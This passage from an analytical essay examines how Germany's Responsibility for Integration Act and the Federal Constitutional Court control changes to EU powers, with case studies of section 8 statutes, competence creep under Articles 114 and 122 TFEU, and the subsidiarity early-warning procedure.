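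| 8 | Flexibility clause | Pass a statute before the vote | Germany votes no |
| 9 | Emergency brake | Instruct the minister | The minister has no duty to use the brake |
| 10 | National veto over the general and family-law passerelles | Resolve to reject | No veto, but section 4 still applies |

Under section 2 and most of section 3, parliament can act after the vote in Brussels, because the changes they cover take effect only once every member state has approved them. A passerelle binds Germany as soon as governments have adopted it, so a statute passed afterwards would come too late. Sections 4, 7 and 8 therefore require a statute to be in force before Germany's representative votes.

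The English text of section 6 contains a misprint. It refers to Article 331 TFEU, which is about how a state joins an existing enhanced cooperation. The German text refers to Article 333, which contains the passerelle, as does Gröning-von Thüna's table of the Act's provisions.

A resolution is easier to obtain than a statute because it skips the readings and may not need a vote of the full Bundestag. *Unionsvorlagen* (2026), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook, explains that the committee on EU affairs may exercise the Bundestag's rights under the Act wherever the Act does not demand a statute. So in principle, a committee could approve the end of Germany's veto in foreign policy on its own. Gröning-von Thüna considers such committee decisions largely theoretical, since the lead committee must first agree and every other committee involved must give its view. Still, the possibility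 is odd in an Act that exists because the court wanted members to answer to voters for these decisions.

### Why abstaining also needs approval

Sections 3(3) to 8 forbid the German representative to approve a proposal or to abstain without parliament's consent. The ban on abstaining matters because, under the treaties, an abstention does not stop the European Council or the Council from acting unanimously. If 26 governments vote for a switch to majority voting and Germany abstains, the switch goes through. If the rule covered only yes votes, the government could give up Germany's veto without parliament's consent by abstaining.

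Without either option, the representative has to vote no. This applies whether the Bundestag has defeated the bill, a committee is still discussing it or the government never introduced one. A government that wants the measure therefore has to find parliamentary time for the bill before the vote in Brussels.

In von Arnauld and Hufeld (2018), *Systematischer Kommentar zu den Lissabon-Begleitgesetzen*, a legal commentary on the Act, Hufeld calls the required statute a "mandate law". On this account, the Act restrains parliament as well as the government. By ratifying Lisbon without such safeguards, the Bundestag would have given up part of its control over the treaties and the constitution, and Hufeld thinks the court was right to stop it. This explains why the legislature, which had chosen a lighter procedure in 2008, had to accept a heavier one a year later.

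### The brake, the veto and the duty to explain

Under Section 9, by contrast, the Bundestag can give the minister a binding instruction to use the emergency brake on a draft law. Where the subject mainly concerns the federal states, an instruction from the Bundesrat is enough. Hufeld describes a minister in this position as parliament's messenger.

The court had gone further and held that the minister may use the brake *only* on parliament's instructions. Section 9 omits the word "only". It sets out when the minister must act but leaves open whether the minister may act alone. Under this wording, a minister could perhaps use the brake while the Bundestag was still deliberating. That would ease Halberstam and Möllers's objection that the requirement makes a German safeguard harder to use, but it would contravene the judgment.

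Section 10 governs the veto that the treaties give national parliaments over the general and family-law passerelles. Section 4 can also block these passerelles, because it makes Germany vote no unless parliament has passed a statute, but it only takes effect at the vote. A rejection under section 10 ends the initiative months earlier, and the president of the chamber sends it directly to the EU institutions rather than relying on the government to deliver it.

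None of this helps members who learn of a proposal too late, so Section 13 obliges the government to inform both chambers as early as possible, including when the Council starts preparing a passerelle. Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, the government must explain how the proposal would affect the Union's treaty foundations and why it is necessary. The government has less time in urgent cases, so that parliament can still deal with the matter properly, and may take longer if the analysis is unusually extensive. For ordinary EU legislation, it must also tell the Bundestag whether it thinks the Union has the power to act.

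### One law from proposal to vote

The Council created the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in 2007 to advise the Union's institutions and member states on fundamental rights. The Lisbon Treaty later brought police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters fully into the Union's regular legal order. The Commission then proposed a regulation under the flexibility clause to extend the agency's remit to this field. Under section 8, the federal government (Bundesregierung) had to introduce a bill. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Rates* (2021) gives most of the dates.

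| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | The Commission proposes the regulation |
| 28 June 2021 | The Council agrees on its text |
| 6 July 2021 | The European Parliament consents |
| 26 November 2021 | The Bundesrat raises no objection to the German bill |
| 29 November 2021 | Chancellor Angela Merkel sends the bill to the Bundestag |
| 5 April 2022 | The Council adopts the regulation |

The whole process took 22 months. By July 2021 little remained to be done in Brussels except the final vote, but the Council did not adopt the regulation for another nine months. The Bundestag did not receive the bill until almost five months into that period, partly because Germany held an election in September 2021.

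The bill is very short. It allows the German representative to approve the Commission's proposal in its version of 28 June 2021, or in a version with corrected language. This binds the government, because Germany would need a new statute to approve the proposal if the Council changed its substance. But the Bundestag could only approve or reject the regulation, not rewrite it. Governments had negotiated the text over the previous year, with Germany chairing the Council for the first half of the work. The government listed no other options in the bill's "Alternatives" section, a standard part of German bills.

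A bill from March 2021 is more direct about this. It concerned Pericles IV, a programme of seminars, internships and staff exchanges for officials who fight euro counterfeiting. The Union needed the flexibility clause to extend the programme to the eight member states that did not then use the euro. Under "Alternatives", the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Vorschlag für eine Verordnung (EU) .../... des Rates* (2021) explains that without the statute Germany would have to vote no, and that a single refusal would defeat the regulation.

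The programme had a budget of about €6.2 million for seven years. Merkel nevertheless told the Bundesrat in her covering letter that the bill transferred sovereign rights under Article 23, so the Bundesrat had nine weeks to comment. The Commission made its proposal in May 2018, the bill reached the Bundesrat in March 2021, and the Council adopted the regulation that September, with effect from the previous January. The German procedure therefore accounts for at most about six of the 40 months between proposal and adoption.

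In the third case, the text was incomplete when parliament first saw it. "Europe for Citizens" funds town-twinning, remembrance projects and debates about Europe. The Commission proposed a new round in December 2011, and the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Rates* (2013) went to the Bundesrat on 19 July 2013. The budget was still in brackets because negotiators had not settled it. The government expected the final figure to be lower than the Commission's proposal and promised an updated text before the law passed. The Bundesrat's deadline was 20 September, two days before a federal election, so the next Bundestag had to take up the bill. The old programme ran out at the end of the year, and the Council adopted its successor only in April 2014. Germany was not solely responsible for the gap, since Britain also required an act of parliament at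 the time.

### How many laws, and did anyone object?

The Bundestag's data handbook has no separate count of section 8 laws. But since Germany cannot approve an Article 352 measure, or abstain on it, without a statute, every such measure that the Council has adopted since Lisbon implies a German authorisation. There are at least nine:

- the electronic edition of the Official Journal (2013)
- two five-year work frameworks for the Agency for Fundamental Rights (2013 and 2017)
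- "Europe for Citizens" (2014)
- the deposit of the Union's historical archives in Florence (2015)
- two extensions of the Pericles programme (2015 and 2021)
- a regular summit with employers and trade unions (2016)
- the agency's wider remit (2022)

The number of statutes may differ slightly, because one statute can authorise more than one measure.

This is far below what the Bundestag expected. At a hearing in August 2009, the political scientist Andreas Maurer estimated that the clause would come up 20 to 30 times a year, according to Gröning-von Thüna. At that rate, parliament would have passed well over 200 such laws by the end of 2022. Another expert, the lawyer Christian Calliess, called the Act a "Sunday law", meant for rare occasions, which proved much closer to the truth. None of the Act's clauses was used in its first year.

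This is partly because Lisbon gave the Union specific powers for things it had previously done under the flexibility clause, such as giving financial aid to countries outside the Union. The Council approved aid for Georgia, Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Armenia on the old legal basis, at a meeting that began the day before Lisbon took effect, so section 8 did not apply. Such aid now has its own treaty article and needs no German statute.

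The Bundestag does not appear to have refused any section 8 bill. The list above cannot prove this, since it would omit any measure Germany had blocked, but a refusal would have been notable in both Brussels and Berlin. Amending the bills could hardly matter, because they only authorise a vote on a fixed text. It is harder to establish whether members seriously debated any of them. They had little reason to, given the subjects, and the Bundesrat let the agency bill through without objection.

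In any case, a record without refusals is weak evidence, because most government bills pass. Between 2009 and 2021, the Bundestag passed 1,365 of the 1,497 bills that governments introduced, or 91%, according to its *Statistik zur Gesetzgebung* (2026). At that rate, nine bills drawn at random would all pass about 43% of the time (0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43). Section 8 bills are less controversial than most, so the chance of all nine passing was presumably higher.

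A statute lets voters see which parties are responsible, but usually not which members, because the Bundestag normally votes by show of hands and keeps no record of how each member voted. According to the same statistics, only 46 of the 547 laws it passed between 2017 and 2021 had a recorded vote in the final readings. The Act does not require a recorded vote under any of its clauses, including the one on giving up the veto on tax.

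### How closely the Bundestag looks at EU business

A section 8 bill at least guarantees that a proposal reaches the plenary, which very few EU documents do. Between 2021 and 2025 the Bundestag formally received 3,651 EU documents, and committees brought 37 of them, about 1%, before the plenary with a recommendation. The Bundestag therefore passes a statute for seminars on forged banknotes, while most EU proposals, including many with far larger consequences, never reach the plenary.

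Gröning-von Thüna warns against reading too much into the low number of formal opinions. Members of the governing parties prefer to influence ministers in internal working groups, where they can criticise their own side without embarrassing it. Opposition members lack this channel and gained most from the new rights to information. They tabled many more motions on European subjects after 2009, although the majority usually voted them down. Members also coped with the large number of documents better than sceptics had predicted, helped by around 30 parliamentary staff who sorted and summarised them. However, the government wrote no reports on Council working groups attended by officials from Berlin or Bonn, so it had none to send to parliament.

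The governing majority can also use delay against the opposition. According to Gröning-von Thüna, it can use its control of committee agendas to avoid a vote that would divide the coalition. For instance, the opposition has eight weeks to object that a proposal should be left to the member states, and the majority can let that deadline pass without a vote. Delay does not help a government that wants to vote yes under section 8, because Germany must vote no if the bill is stuck in committee.

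By early 2010, when the Bundestag considered Iceland's application to join the Union, members had accepted the court's view that silence does not count as agreement. A companion law on cooperation between government and parliament requires the government to seek the Bundestag's agreement before accession talks open. In an earlier term, ministers had treated the absence of an opinion from the Bundestag as agreement. This time the Social Democrats moved in committee to record that the Bundestag had not yet agreed. Nobody opposed talks with Iceland, but the Social Democrats feared that a quick German yes in the Council would set a precedent for acting without the Bundestag's agreement. The governing parties passed an explicit motion before the Council decided, which set a precedent for seeking that agreement first.

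### The euro votes of May 2010

Weeks later, members learned that a formal vote can give them little control when time is short. On the morning of 7 May 2010, Merkel attended the Bundestag's debate on emergency loans for Greece. That evening, at a summit in Brussels, she faced demands for a rescue package for the whole euro area, which Gröning-von Thüna estimates was eleven times as large. The Commission, the European Central Bank and other governments argued that banks were ceasing to lend to each other and that the euro economy was in danger. The Union adopted a regulation on part of the package on 11 May, and the Bundestag voted on the German guarantees on 21 May, two weeks after the summit.

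Members could no longer change the result on either Greece or the wider package, only approve or reject it. Opposition speakers complained bitterly about this in the debate. Gröning-von Thüna accepts that the chancellor had the right, and perhaps the duty, to act as quickly as she thought necessary. But the government agreed to the regulation of 11 May without first giving the Bundestag a chance to state its opinion, although Article 23(3) of the Basic Law requires it to. It remained unclear whether the government had lacked the information beforehand or had withheld it. Gröning-von Thüna thinks members should have insisted harder on rights they already had.

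The Responsibility for Integration Act did not apply, because the clauses it covers do not include emergency aid. Parliament later wrote a similar rule into the laws on the euro rescue funds. The government needs the full Bundestag's approval before it agrees to new loans or guarantees that affect the Bundestag's overall responsibility for the budget.

### Deterrent or formality?

The sparse record could mean that the Act deters attempts to get around it. If so, we would expect governments to drop or reshape proposals because they doubt that the Bundestag would agree. There is no sign of this for the passerelles. The Commission's attempts in 2018 and 2019 failed before Germany needed to pass a statute, and the effect of the German requirement cannot be separated from that of the other governments' vetoes.

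Deterrence is more plausible for the flexibility clause. Using Article 352 requires a German statute and months of waiting, which gives Commission officials a good reason to look for another legal basis. Deterrence could explain why the clause has been used less than Maurer forecast, for fewer than one measure a year, but the new powers in the Lisbon Treaty could explain this equally well. If officials choose another basis to avoid the German vote, the Union does just as much and the German parliament loses its say over the measure.

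The three bills suggest that parliament's approval is a formality. The government gave the Bundestag no real alternative in any of them, and in the agency's case it had settled the text in Brussels before it asked parliament. Approval also went smoothly in 2022, when the EU added sanctions violations to its list of EU crimes. Section 7 required a German statute before Germany could vote yes, and parliament passed it within the six months between the Commission's proposal and the Council's decision.

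However, the outcomes in these cases reflect the stakes more than the procedure. Refusing Pericles would have done Germany very little harm, but nobody had a reason to refuse. Refusing the euro package might have set off a financial panic, so members with serious doubts voted for it anyway. A passerelle vote would fall between the two. Members would have a reason to refuse, because approval would give up a veto that Germany could hardly recover. They would also be free to refuse, because the existing voting rule would stay in place and nobody would be harmed immediately.

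The foreign policy passerelle is the most likely first test, given the eleven governments' letter of September 2026. Section 5 requires only a resolution for it, which the governing majority could pass quickly.

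## How do powers grow when no approval clause is triggered?

The Responsibility for Integration Act covers only the treaty clauses it names. If the Union extends its activity by reading an ordinary power broadly, Germany's minister can vote yes, or be outvoted, without any statute or resolution from the Bundestag. Scholars use the term competence creep when the Union comes to do more through interpretation, choice of legal basis or practice while the list of powers in the treaties stays the same. According to Velyvyte, Mark Pollack coined the term in a 1994 article on the Community's expanding agenda, and Stephen Weatherill made it popular ten years later.

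Creep is hard to measure because the volume of EU law also grows when the Union uses powers it plainly has. beck-aktuell's *EU-Bürokratieindex* (2026) reports that EU law in force has grown by 118% since 2010, to almost 48,000 pages without annexes. The member states ratified no large treaty reform in that period, but one of the main causes of the increase is sanctions law, where the Union's power is undisputed, so the evidence for creep has to come from individual measures.

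### How the legal basis decides who has a veto

Every binding EU act must rest on a treaty article, called its legal basis. That article determines how the Council votes, what part the European Parliament plays and whether the German government needs the Bundestag's approval first.

Article 114 TFEU lets the Union align national laws to help the internal market work. The Council decides by qualified majority, together with the European Parliament. The flexibility clause, Article 352, requires a unanimous vote in the Council and a statute in Germany, but it applies only where no other power exists. The more broadly Article 114 is read, the less often those approvals are needed.

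Suppose the Commission wants a law that could plausibly rest on either Article 114 or Article 352. If it drafts the law as an alignment of national rules and cites Article 114, the German government can vote yes without a statute authorising it to do so, and the other governments can outvote it if it votes no. Ministers who think the proposal belongs under Article 352 will struggle to move it there, because the Council normally needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes.

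Once the law is in force, an outvoted government has about two months to ask the Court of Justice to annul it. The judges decide whether the chosen article fits the law's aim and content. If it fits, a wish to avoid a veto does not make the choice unlawful.

### Tobacco advertising and the "drafting guide"

The Court set its best-known limit on Article 114 in a case that Germany brought. In 1998 the Community banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty's public health article ruled out harmonising national health laws, so the legislature relied on the internal-market power. Germany was outvoted and challenged the directive in court.

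In October 2000 the Court annulled the directive. It held that the internal-market article confers no general power to regulate the market. A law based on that article must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national rules are not enough to justify one. A ban on advertising in magazines could have passed this test because magazines cross borders, but a ban on advertising on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays could not, because it would not make anything easier to trade.

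In 2003 the EU legislature adopted a narrower tobacco advertising ban, which covered the press, radio, the internet and the sponsorship of cross-border events. Germany sued again, arguing among other things that local newspapers hardly ever leave their own country, and lost in December 2006. The Court had already upheld EU rules on cigarette contents and warnings in 2002, accepting that health could be a decisive consideration in an internal-market law as long as the law also helped trade. In 2010 it upheld price caps on mobile roaming, partly because national governments would otherwise probably have imposed different caps.

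A 2014 case bears most directly on the German statute. The Union had used Article 114 to let its financial markets agency impose emergency bans on short selling (betting that share prices will fall). Britain argued that Article 114 did not allow this. The Court's Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the judges, agreed and thought Article 352 would have been the right basis. The judges upheld the use of Article 114. If they had required Article 352 instead, the Bundestag would have had to pass a statute before Germany could approve the same power.

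Weatherill (2011), in *Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising*, argues that the case law has become a "drafting guide". Officials know which findings about trade and competition a law needs, and they write them in. He notes that almost all challenges to harmonisation measures after 2000 failed. The Commission's defence of its 2022 proposal on media law fits this description. EU Monitor records that the Commission told national parliaments that, under the Court's judgments, the Union may act to protect the internal market in a given field and may consider legitimate public interests in doing so. In cultural policy itself, the Union may only support the member states.

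Still, the 2000 judgment narrowed the second directive, which did not cover advertising on posters or in cinemas. Germany began to phase out tobacco posters only in 2022, under its own law. The Court can limit how much the Union legislates under Article 114, even though it does not stop the Union from legislating near the article's limit.

### A European company by majority vote

The clearest current dispute is about company law. In March 2026 the Commission proposed the EU Inc, a company form meant mainly for start-ups, which founders could register online for €100. It would be a "28th regime" beside the 27 national systems. The Commission based the proposal on Article 114, but Enriques, Nigro and Tröger (2026), in *Brussels should withdraw EU Inc before it goes off*, point out that the Union adopted every earlier European company form under what is now Article 352. The Commission proposed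 a European private company under that article in 2008 and eventually gave up because governments could not agree unanimously.

In 2006 the Court rejected the European Parliament's argument that the regulation on the European Cooperative Society should have rested on the internal-market article, which would have given the Parliament a bigger role. The Court held that the flexibility clause was the right basis because the regulation left national laws unchanged and added a new form of cooperative alongside them, rather than aligning those laws.

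In its July reply to the Bundesrat, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026), the European Commission defends the use of Article 114 by arguing that the regulation would introduce one harmonised form into every national legal system. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 ruling. The European cooperative also became available in every state, and the EU Inc, like the cooperative, would be optional and leave the existing national forms in place. The Commission's better argument is that the proposal regulates far more of a company's life than the cooperative regulation did, and so leaves less to national law. But according to Enriques, Nigro and Tröger, the position the Council adopted in October drops the insolvency chapter and lets national law fill the many gaps.

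The Bundesrat (2026) separately objected on 10 July that the proposal touches tax and the rights of employees, both of which Article 114(2) excludes. For example, the proposal would tax share options only when the employee sells the shares, whereas Germany taxes them when the shares reach the employee's account. The Commission answers that the regulation would harmonise only the timing of the tax. But if the shares later collapse, the timing can determine whether there is any gain to tax.

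In October Udo Di Fabio, one of the eight judges who decided the Lisbon case, concluded in an opinion that the proposal was unlawful. The Federal Chamber of Notaries had commissioned the opinion, and notaries stand to lose business if founders can register companies online. But as Enriques, Nigro and Tröger note, the Council's legal service has similar doubts. They warn that annulment would apply retroactively and leave shareholders personally liable, as partners or sole traders. They probably overstate this risk, because the Court can preserve the effects of an act it annuls. They more persuasively propose a directive requiring each state to offer at least one company form with the features start-ups need. Such a directive would plainly align national laws, so it could be based on Article 114 without stretching the article's meaning.

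### Emergency powers in 2025

Article 122 TFEU lets the Council act on a Commission proposal without involving even the European Parliament in the decision, as the Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025) explains. The Council votes by qualified majority. The article's first paragraph allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", and its second allows the Union to give financial help to a state in severe difficulty. The euro rescue regulation of May 2010 was based on this article. The Council used it again in the pandemic and the energy crisis, and Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the latest defence loans as part of the same trend.

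These loans come from SAFE, a €150 billion programme that the Council created in May 2025. The Union borrows on the capital markets and lends to states that want to buy defence equipment. Finabel (2026) identifies Article 173(3), on industrial policy, as the alternative legal basis, which would have made the European Parliament a co-legislator. Parliament decided in August 2025 to sue. It asked the Court to keep the regulation's effects in the meantime, according to its *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*. The case, C-560/25, was still pending in April 2026.

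In an earlier case, *Pringle*, the court held that Article 122(1) is not a suitable basis for financial assistance to states with severe financing problems. That ruling does not settle the SAFE case, because states can borrow under SAFE without having such problems. Parliament can argue that the threat from Russia, however serious, is a long-term condition that the treaty's ordinary procedures can address. The Council can answer that states had to raise defence spending suddenly and that Article 122 is meant for the resulting pressure on their economies.

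In December 2025 the Council went further, adopting *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) by majority to immobilise the Russian central bank's assets under Article 122(1). It cited serious economic difficulties caused by Russia's war. The Union had first frozen the assets in 2022 through foreign policy sanctions, which all governments had to agree to renew every six months. The new freeze can last as long as the economic risks persist, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

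Belga News Agency's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court* reports that the Council designed the freeze so that no single state could release the assets by vetoing a renewal. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) calls it a "legal workaround". Under the Court's case law, an institution misuses its powers if its main purpose is to evade a procedure that the treaty specifically prescribes for the situation. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze remains foreign policy in substance and that deciding on it by majority violates the principle of conferral. Supporters can reply that releasing such large sums to Russia could prolong a war that does economic damage throughout the Union. But almost any foreign policy crisis has economic effects, so this reasoning could move much of foreign policy to majority voting.

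The Russian central bank challenged the regulation at the EU's General Court in early 2026 (T-150/26). In May it brought a second case, against a regulation that reserves the Union's right to use frozen assets to service its loan to Ukraine, according to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euronews, about the first case, that the Commission was "fully confident" that the regulation was legal. Hungary had made similar complaints about the voting rule in December.

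For German constitutional law, the freeze is the most striking of these cases. Governments would have needed the foreign policy passerelle to move sanctions openly to majority voting, and Germany's government would also have needed a prior resolution of the Bundestag. Article 122 allowed majority voting on one important measure without either.

| Measure | Basis used | Basis critics prefer | What the choice avoids |
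|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE loans | Article 122 | Article 173(3), industrial policy | The European Parliament as co-legislator |
| Freeze of Russian central bank assets | Article 122(1) | Foreign policy sanctions | Every government's veto over renewal |
| EU Inc | Article 114 | Article 352 | Every government's veto and the German statute |

SIEPS (2025), the Swedish institute that published Kreilinger's paper, warns that the choice of legal basis may also lead states opposed to the asset freeze to retaliate by blocking other decisions that still require unanimity.

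### Judgments, money and guidelines

The Union can also do more without passing a law on the subject. In 1971 the Court held that the Community had an implied power to negotiate a road transport agreement with outside countries because it had already adopted common rules on the matter, although the treaty gave it no express power. In 2007 the Court ruled that a strike can violate a company's freedom to establish itself in another member state. The treaty excludes the right to strike from the Union's powers over social policy, but the Court held that states and trade unions must still respect the market freedoms. *Competence Creep and General Principles of Law* (Prechal, 2010) describes a subtler process, in which judges test national measures that fall within the scope of EU law against general principles such as equal treatment. This can create new duties for the state that no legislature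 voted on.

Money gives the Union influence over subjects on which it cannot legislate. After the pandemic it paid states from a recovery fund as they met agreed milestones, and Poland's milestones included changes to how it disciplined judges. The states must have independent courts, but the Union has no general power to organise them. Eurojus' *The key is in the door* (2026) describes a case in which four associations of European judges challenged the Council's approval of Poland's milestones because they thought the conditions fell short of the Court of Justice's standards. Hungary's funding raised a similar complaint. Agence Europe's *Advocate General of EU Court of Justice proposes cancelling unfreezing* reports the Advocate General's advice, from February 2026, that the Court should annul the Commission's decision to release €10.2 billion to Hungary. In both disputes, the critics wanted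 the Union to be stricter. The conditions are not orders, because a government may refuse the money, but few governments would give up billions to defend the limits on the Union's powers.

Soft law, such as recommendations and guidelines, is not binding, but national courts must take recommendations into account, and companies often follow guidelines because the authority that wrote them also enforces the law. Alongside the EU Inc, the European Commission adopted a recommendation defining an innovative start-up. When the Bundesrat complained that one criterion was unclear, the Commission replied that state aid law already used a similar one. No minister had to vote on the recommendation, but other laws and funding programmes can now adopt its definitions.

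### Do governments want the growth?

Ministers vote on every measure under Articles 114 and 122, so "competence creep" does not happen without governments' knowledge. *Competence Creep Revisited* (Garben 2017) attributes part of this growth in EU powers to governments' "two-level games", in which they negotiate in Brussels and at home at the same time. If a policy would fail at home, ministers can agree on it with their European colleagues and return with a legal obligation to carry it out.

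The other cause Garben identifies is the design of the treaties. The internal market is an aim that cuts across subjects, since health, media and company law all affect trade. Reserving more powers to the states would not stop the growth, because the Union can regulate the same subjects through its power over the internal market.

In *Empire of Law*, a report for the think tank MCC Brussels, Siegert gives a more hostile account of circumvention, with chapters on the Greek debt crisis, glyphosate, guidelines for online platforms and the recovery funds. The report is partisan. MCC Brussels's parent college received its endowment from Viktor Orbán's government. The Greek case also fits Garben's account better than Siegert's, since national governments, above all Germany's, shaped the rescue.

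If governments want the EU's powers to grow, the complaint that Brussels takes powers from the states against their will is much weaker, although outvoted governments can still make it. But two-level games let governments avoid the parliamentary accountability that the German court demanded, so the case for a parliamentary check on them gets stronger the more willingly they take part.

Garben argues, however, that legislation on broad legal bases, the usual target of criticism, is the form of competence creep that is least troubling for democracy. The European Parliament and the Council debate such laws and can amend or repeal them, while undoing a judgment that interprets the treaty may require a treaty change. This complicates the case for moving measures to Article 352. If the EU Inc proposal were moved there, the Bundestag would gain a vote on it, but the European Parliament, which can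 now amend it, could only accept or reject it.

### Yellow cards for the wrong offence

The Lisbon Treaty gave national parliaments a control called the early-warning procedure, which Louis describes as a compromise in *National Parliaments and the Principle of Subsidiarity*. Parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law violates subsidiarity, the rule that the Union should act only where the states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each state's parliament has two votes, split equally if it has two chambers, so the 27 states have 54 votes in total.

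If objections reach a third of the votes, now 18, the Commission must review its draft. For police and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter, or 14 votes. After this "yellow card", the Commission may keep, change or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. An "orange card" requires a majority, 28 votes, and applies only to drafts under the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission then keeps the draft, 55% of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. National parliaments have triggered three yellow cards and no orange cards.

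| Year | Proposal | Votes against | Needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Regulation on the right to strike | 19 of 54 | 18 | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | European Public Prosecutor's Office | 18 of 56 | 14 | The Commission kept it; 20 states set up the office in 2017 |
| 2016 | Equal pay rules for workers posted abroad | 22 of 56 | 19 | The Commission kept it; it became law in 2018 |

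Even the first card was only a partial success. The Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing the regulation for lack of political support. The proposal rested on Article 352, so a single government could have blocked it anyway. It was also a response to the 2007 ruling on strikes, which the parliaments could not change and which remained in force after the withdrawal.

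In most years since 2016, national parliaments have not come close to the yellow card threshold. In 2021 no proposal drew more than three objections, worth at most six votes, according to Agence Europe's *National parliaments do not challenge European legislative initiatives*. At the end of 2024 the conference of national parliaments' EU committees recommended lowering the threshold. The Commission replied that this would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*.

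Even with a lower threshold, the procedure would not test whether the Union has the power to act. Subsidiarity concerns whether the Union should use a power it shares with the member states, which assumes that the power exists. In June 2026 a speaker in a committee of the Hessischer Landtag (2026), Hesse's state parliament, accused the Commission of misusing Article 114 to steer industrial and climate policy. But the speaker's parliamentary group found no breach of subsidiarity, because no member state could secure supply chains or meet global subsidy competition alone. Both judgments can be correct, because Union action on the problems that most need a European answer easily passes the subsidiarity test, even when the treaties provide no power to take it.

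The procedure also covers only draft legislative acts. Regulations under Article 122 are not legislative acts, so national parliaments could not use the procedure to object to the regulations on the SAFE loans or the Russian assets.

After an EU law has passed, a national parliament can have its government challenge it at the Court of Justice through a subsidiarity action. The French National Assembly brought the first such action, against the Union's 2024 regulation on sharing responsibility for asylum seekers, as eucrim's *Case C-553/24* records. In June 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges to reject it (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24*, 2026). In her view, parliaments may use this action only to argue subsidiarity in the narrow sense, and arguments that the Union lacked the power to act are inadmissible. The legal scholar Francesco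 Maiani told Courthouse News that the French case was "more theatrical gesture than legal action proper" and found nothing political in Ćapeta's reasoning.

The EU committee of the Bundesrat, Germany's upper chamber, was more alarmed. In its *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the committee argues that nobody can assess subsidiarity without first establishing that the Union has the power to act, and that parliaments often object because they think it doesn't. It adds that nobody could explain why parliaments may challenge an unnecessary law but not one for which the Union has no competence at all. The protocol's wording favours Ćapeta, since it mentions only infringements of subsidiarity, but the committee is right about the consequence. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force Germany to bring a subsidiarity action, even against the governing majority. If the judges follow Ćapeta,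 those members could not use such an action to argue that a law like the EU Inc rests on the wrong treaty article.

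## Does parliament's duty continue after approval, and can courts enforce it?

Even if Ćapeta's narrow reading of the subsidiarity action prevails, German voters and parliamentary groups can argue before the Federal Constitutional Court that the Union lacked the power to act. Since 2009 the court has held that parliament stays responsible for the Union's powers after approving them, and it lets voters sue when parliament neglects this duty. But the court applies a strict test. In the main cases since then, it found that one EU programme exceeded the Union's powers, and Germany kept taking part in it.

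### A duty that outlasts the vote

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled out tacit consent in paragraph 413 of the Lisbon judgment because parliament stays responsible for how a treaty is carried out. In paragraph 245, the court described this responsibility as permanent and placed it on all of Germany's constitutional organs. The duty has no fixed form outside the clauses listed in the Responsibility for Integration Act, but parliament still has to watch how the Union uses its powers and react if it exceeds them.

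Under paragraph 264, Germany must press for change if the Union's powers outgrow its democratic basis, for example because the Union makes most of the laws that matter for democratic self-government. In extreme circumstances, Germany must refuse to take part any further. These duties can apply even if no single measure is unlawful, so the paragraph addresses gradual growth more directly than anything else in the judgment. However, the court did not say how to measure the mismatch between powers and democratic basis or who should check for it, and it has never held that the Union has such a mismatch.

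### How a voter gets into court

*Breaking with Lisbon* (Knecht, 2025) describes Article 38, on which the Lisbon complainants relied, as a gateway that has shaped the Federal Constitutional Court's role in European integration since the Maastricht judgment of 1993. The court later widened it, so a voter can now also complain that the government and the Bundestag failed to act when an EU institution took a power it had not been given. The complaint formally concerns the German bodies because a German court cannot annul an EU act. But the Constitutional Court can declare the act inapplicable in Germany, and under paragraph 241 no other German court may do so.

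In ultra vires review, the judges ask whether the Union has exceeded the powers conferred on it. Since 2010 they have required a manifest breach that also shifts the balance of powers significantly against the member states. In identity review, they ask whether an EU act violates the core of the Basic Law that Article 79(3) protects from amendment, which includes human dignity and democracy. Parliament can cure an ultra vires act by approving a treaty change that supplies the missing power, but it cannot cure a breach of constitutional identity, because even a two-thirds majority may not give up that core.

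### NATO's new tasks

The court first wrote of a continuing responsibility in a NATO case that the government won. In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept that provided for military "crisis response operations" beyond the defence of members' territory. The Bundestag did not vote on it. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a forerunner of the Left party, sued the government, arguing that the concept amended the NATO treaty and so needed parliament's consent.

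The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) conceded much of this. It called the new operations an important expansion of NATO's tasks that the treaty had not implied. It also noted that the 1999 text dropped the 1991 concept's confirmation that members' rights and obligations were unchanged. Still, it found no amendment, because the 1999 text was general, had no ratification clause and obliged no state to join an operation. The court held that states amend a treaty by conduct only if the new content clearly contradicts the old. A government that develops a treaty without amending it exceeds its authority only if it infringes the treaty's "essential structural decisions".

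The judges admitted that such developments can gradually change what a treaty means, but said the Bundestag could question ministers, use its power over the budget, pass a resolution against the concept and, above all, vote on every deployment of German troops. They also wrote that parliament's responsibility extends to the treaty's further execution. The court reused that sentence in 2009, when four of the eight judges were the same. The principle led to a compulsory vote only in 2009, because the Strategic Concept, unlike a passerelle, did not change the treaty's rules.

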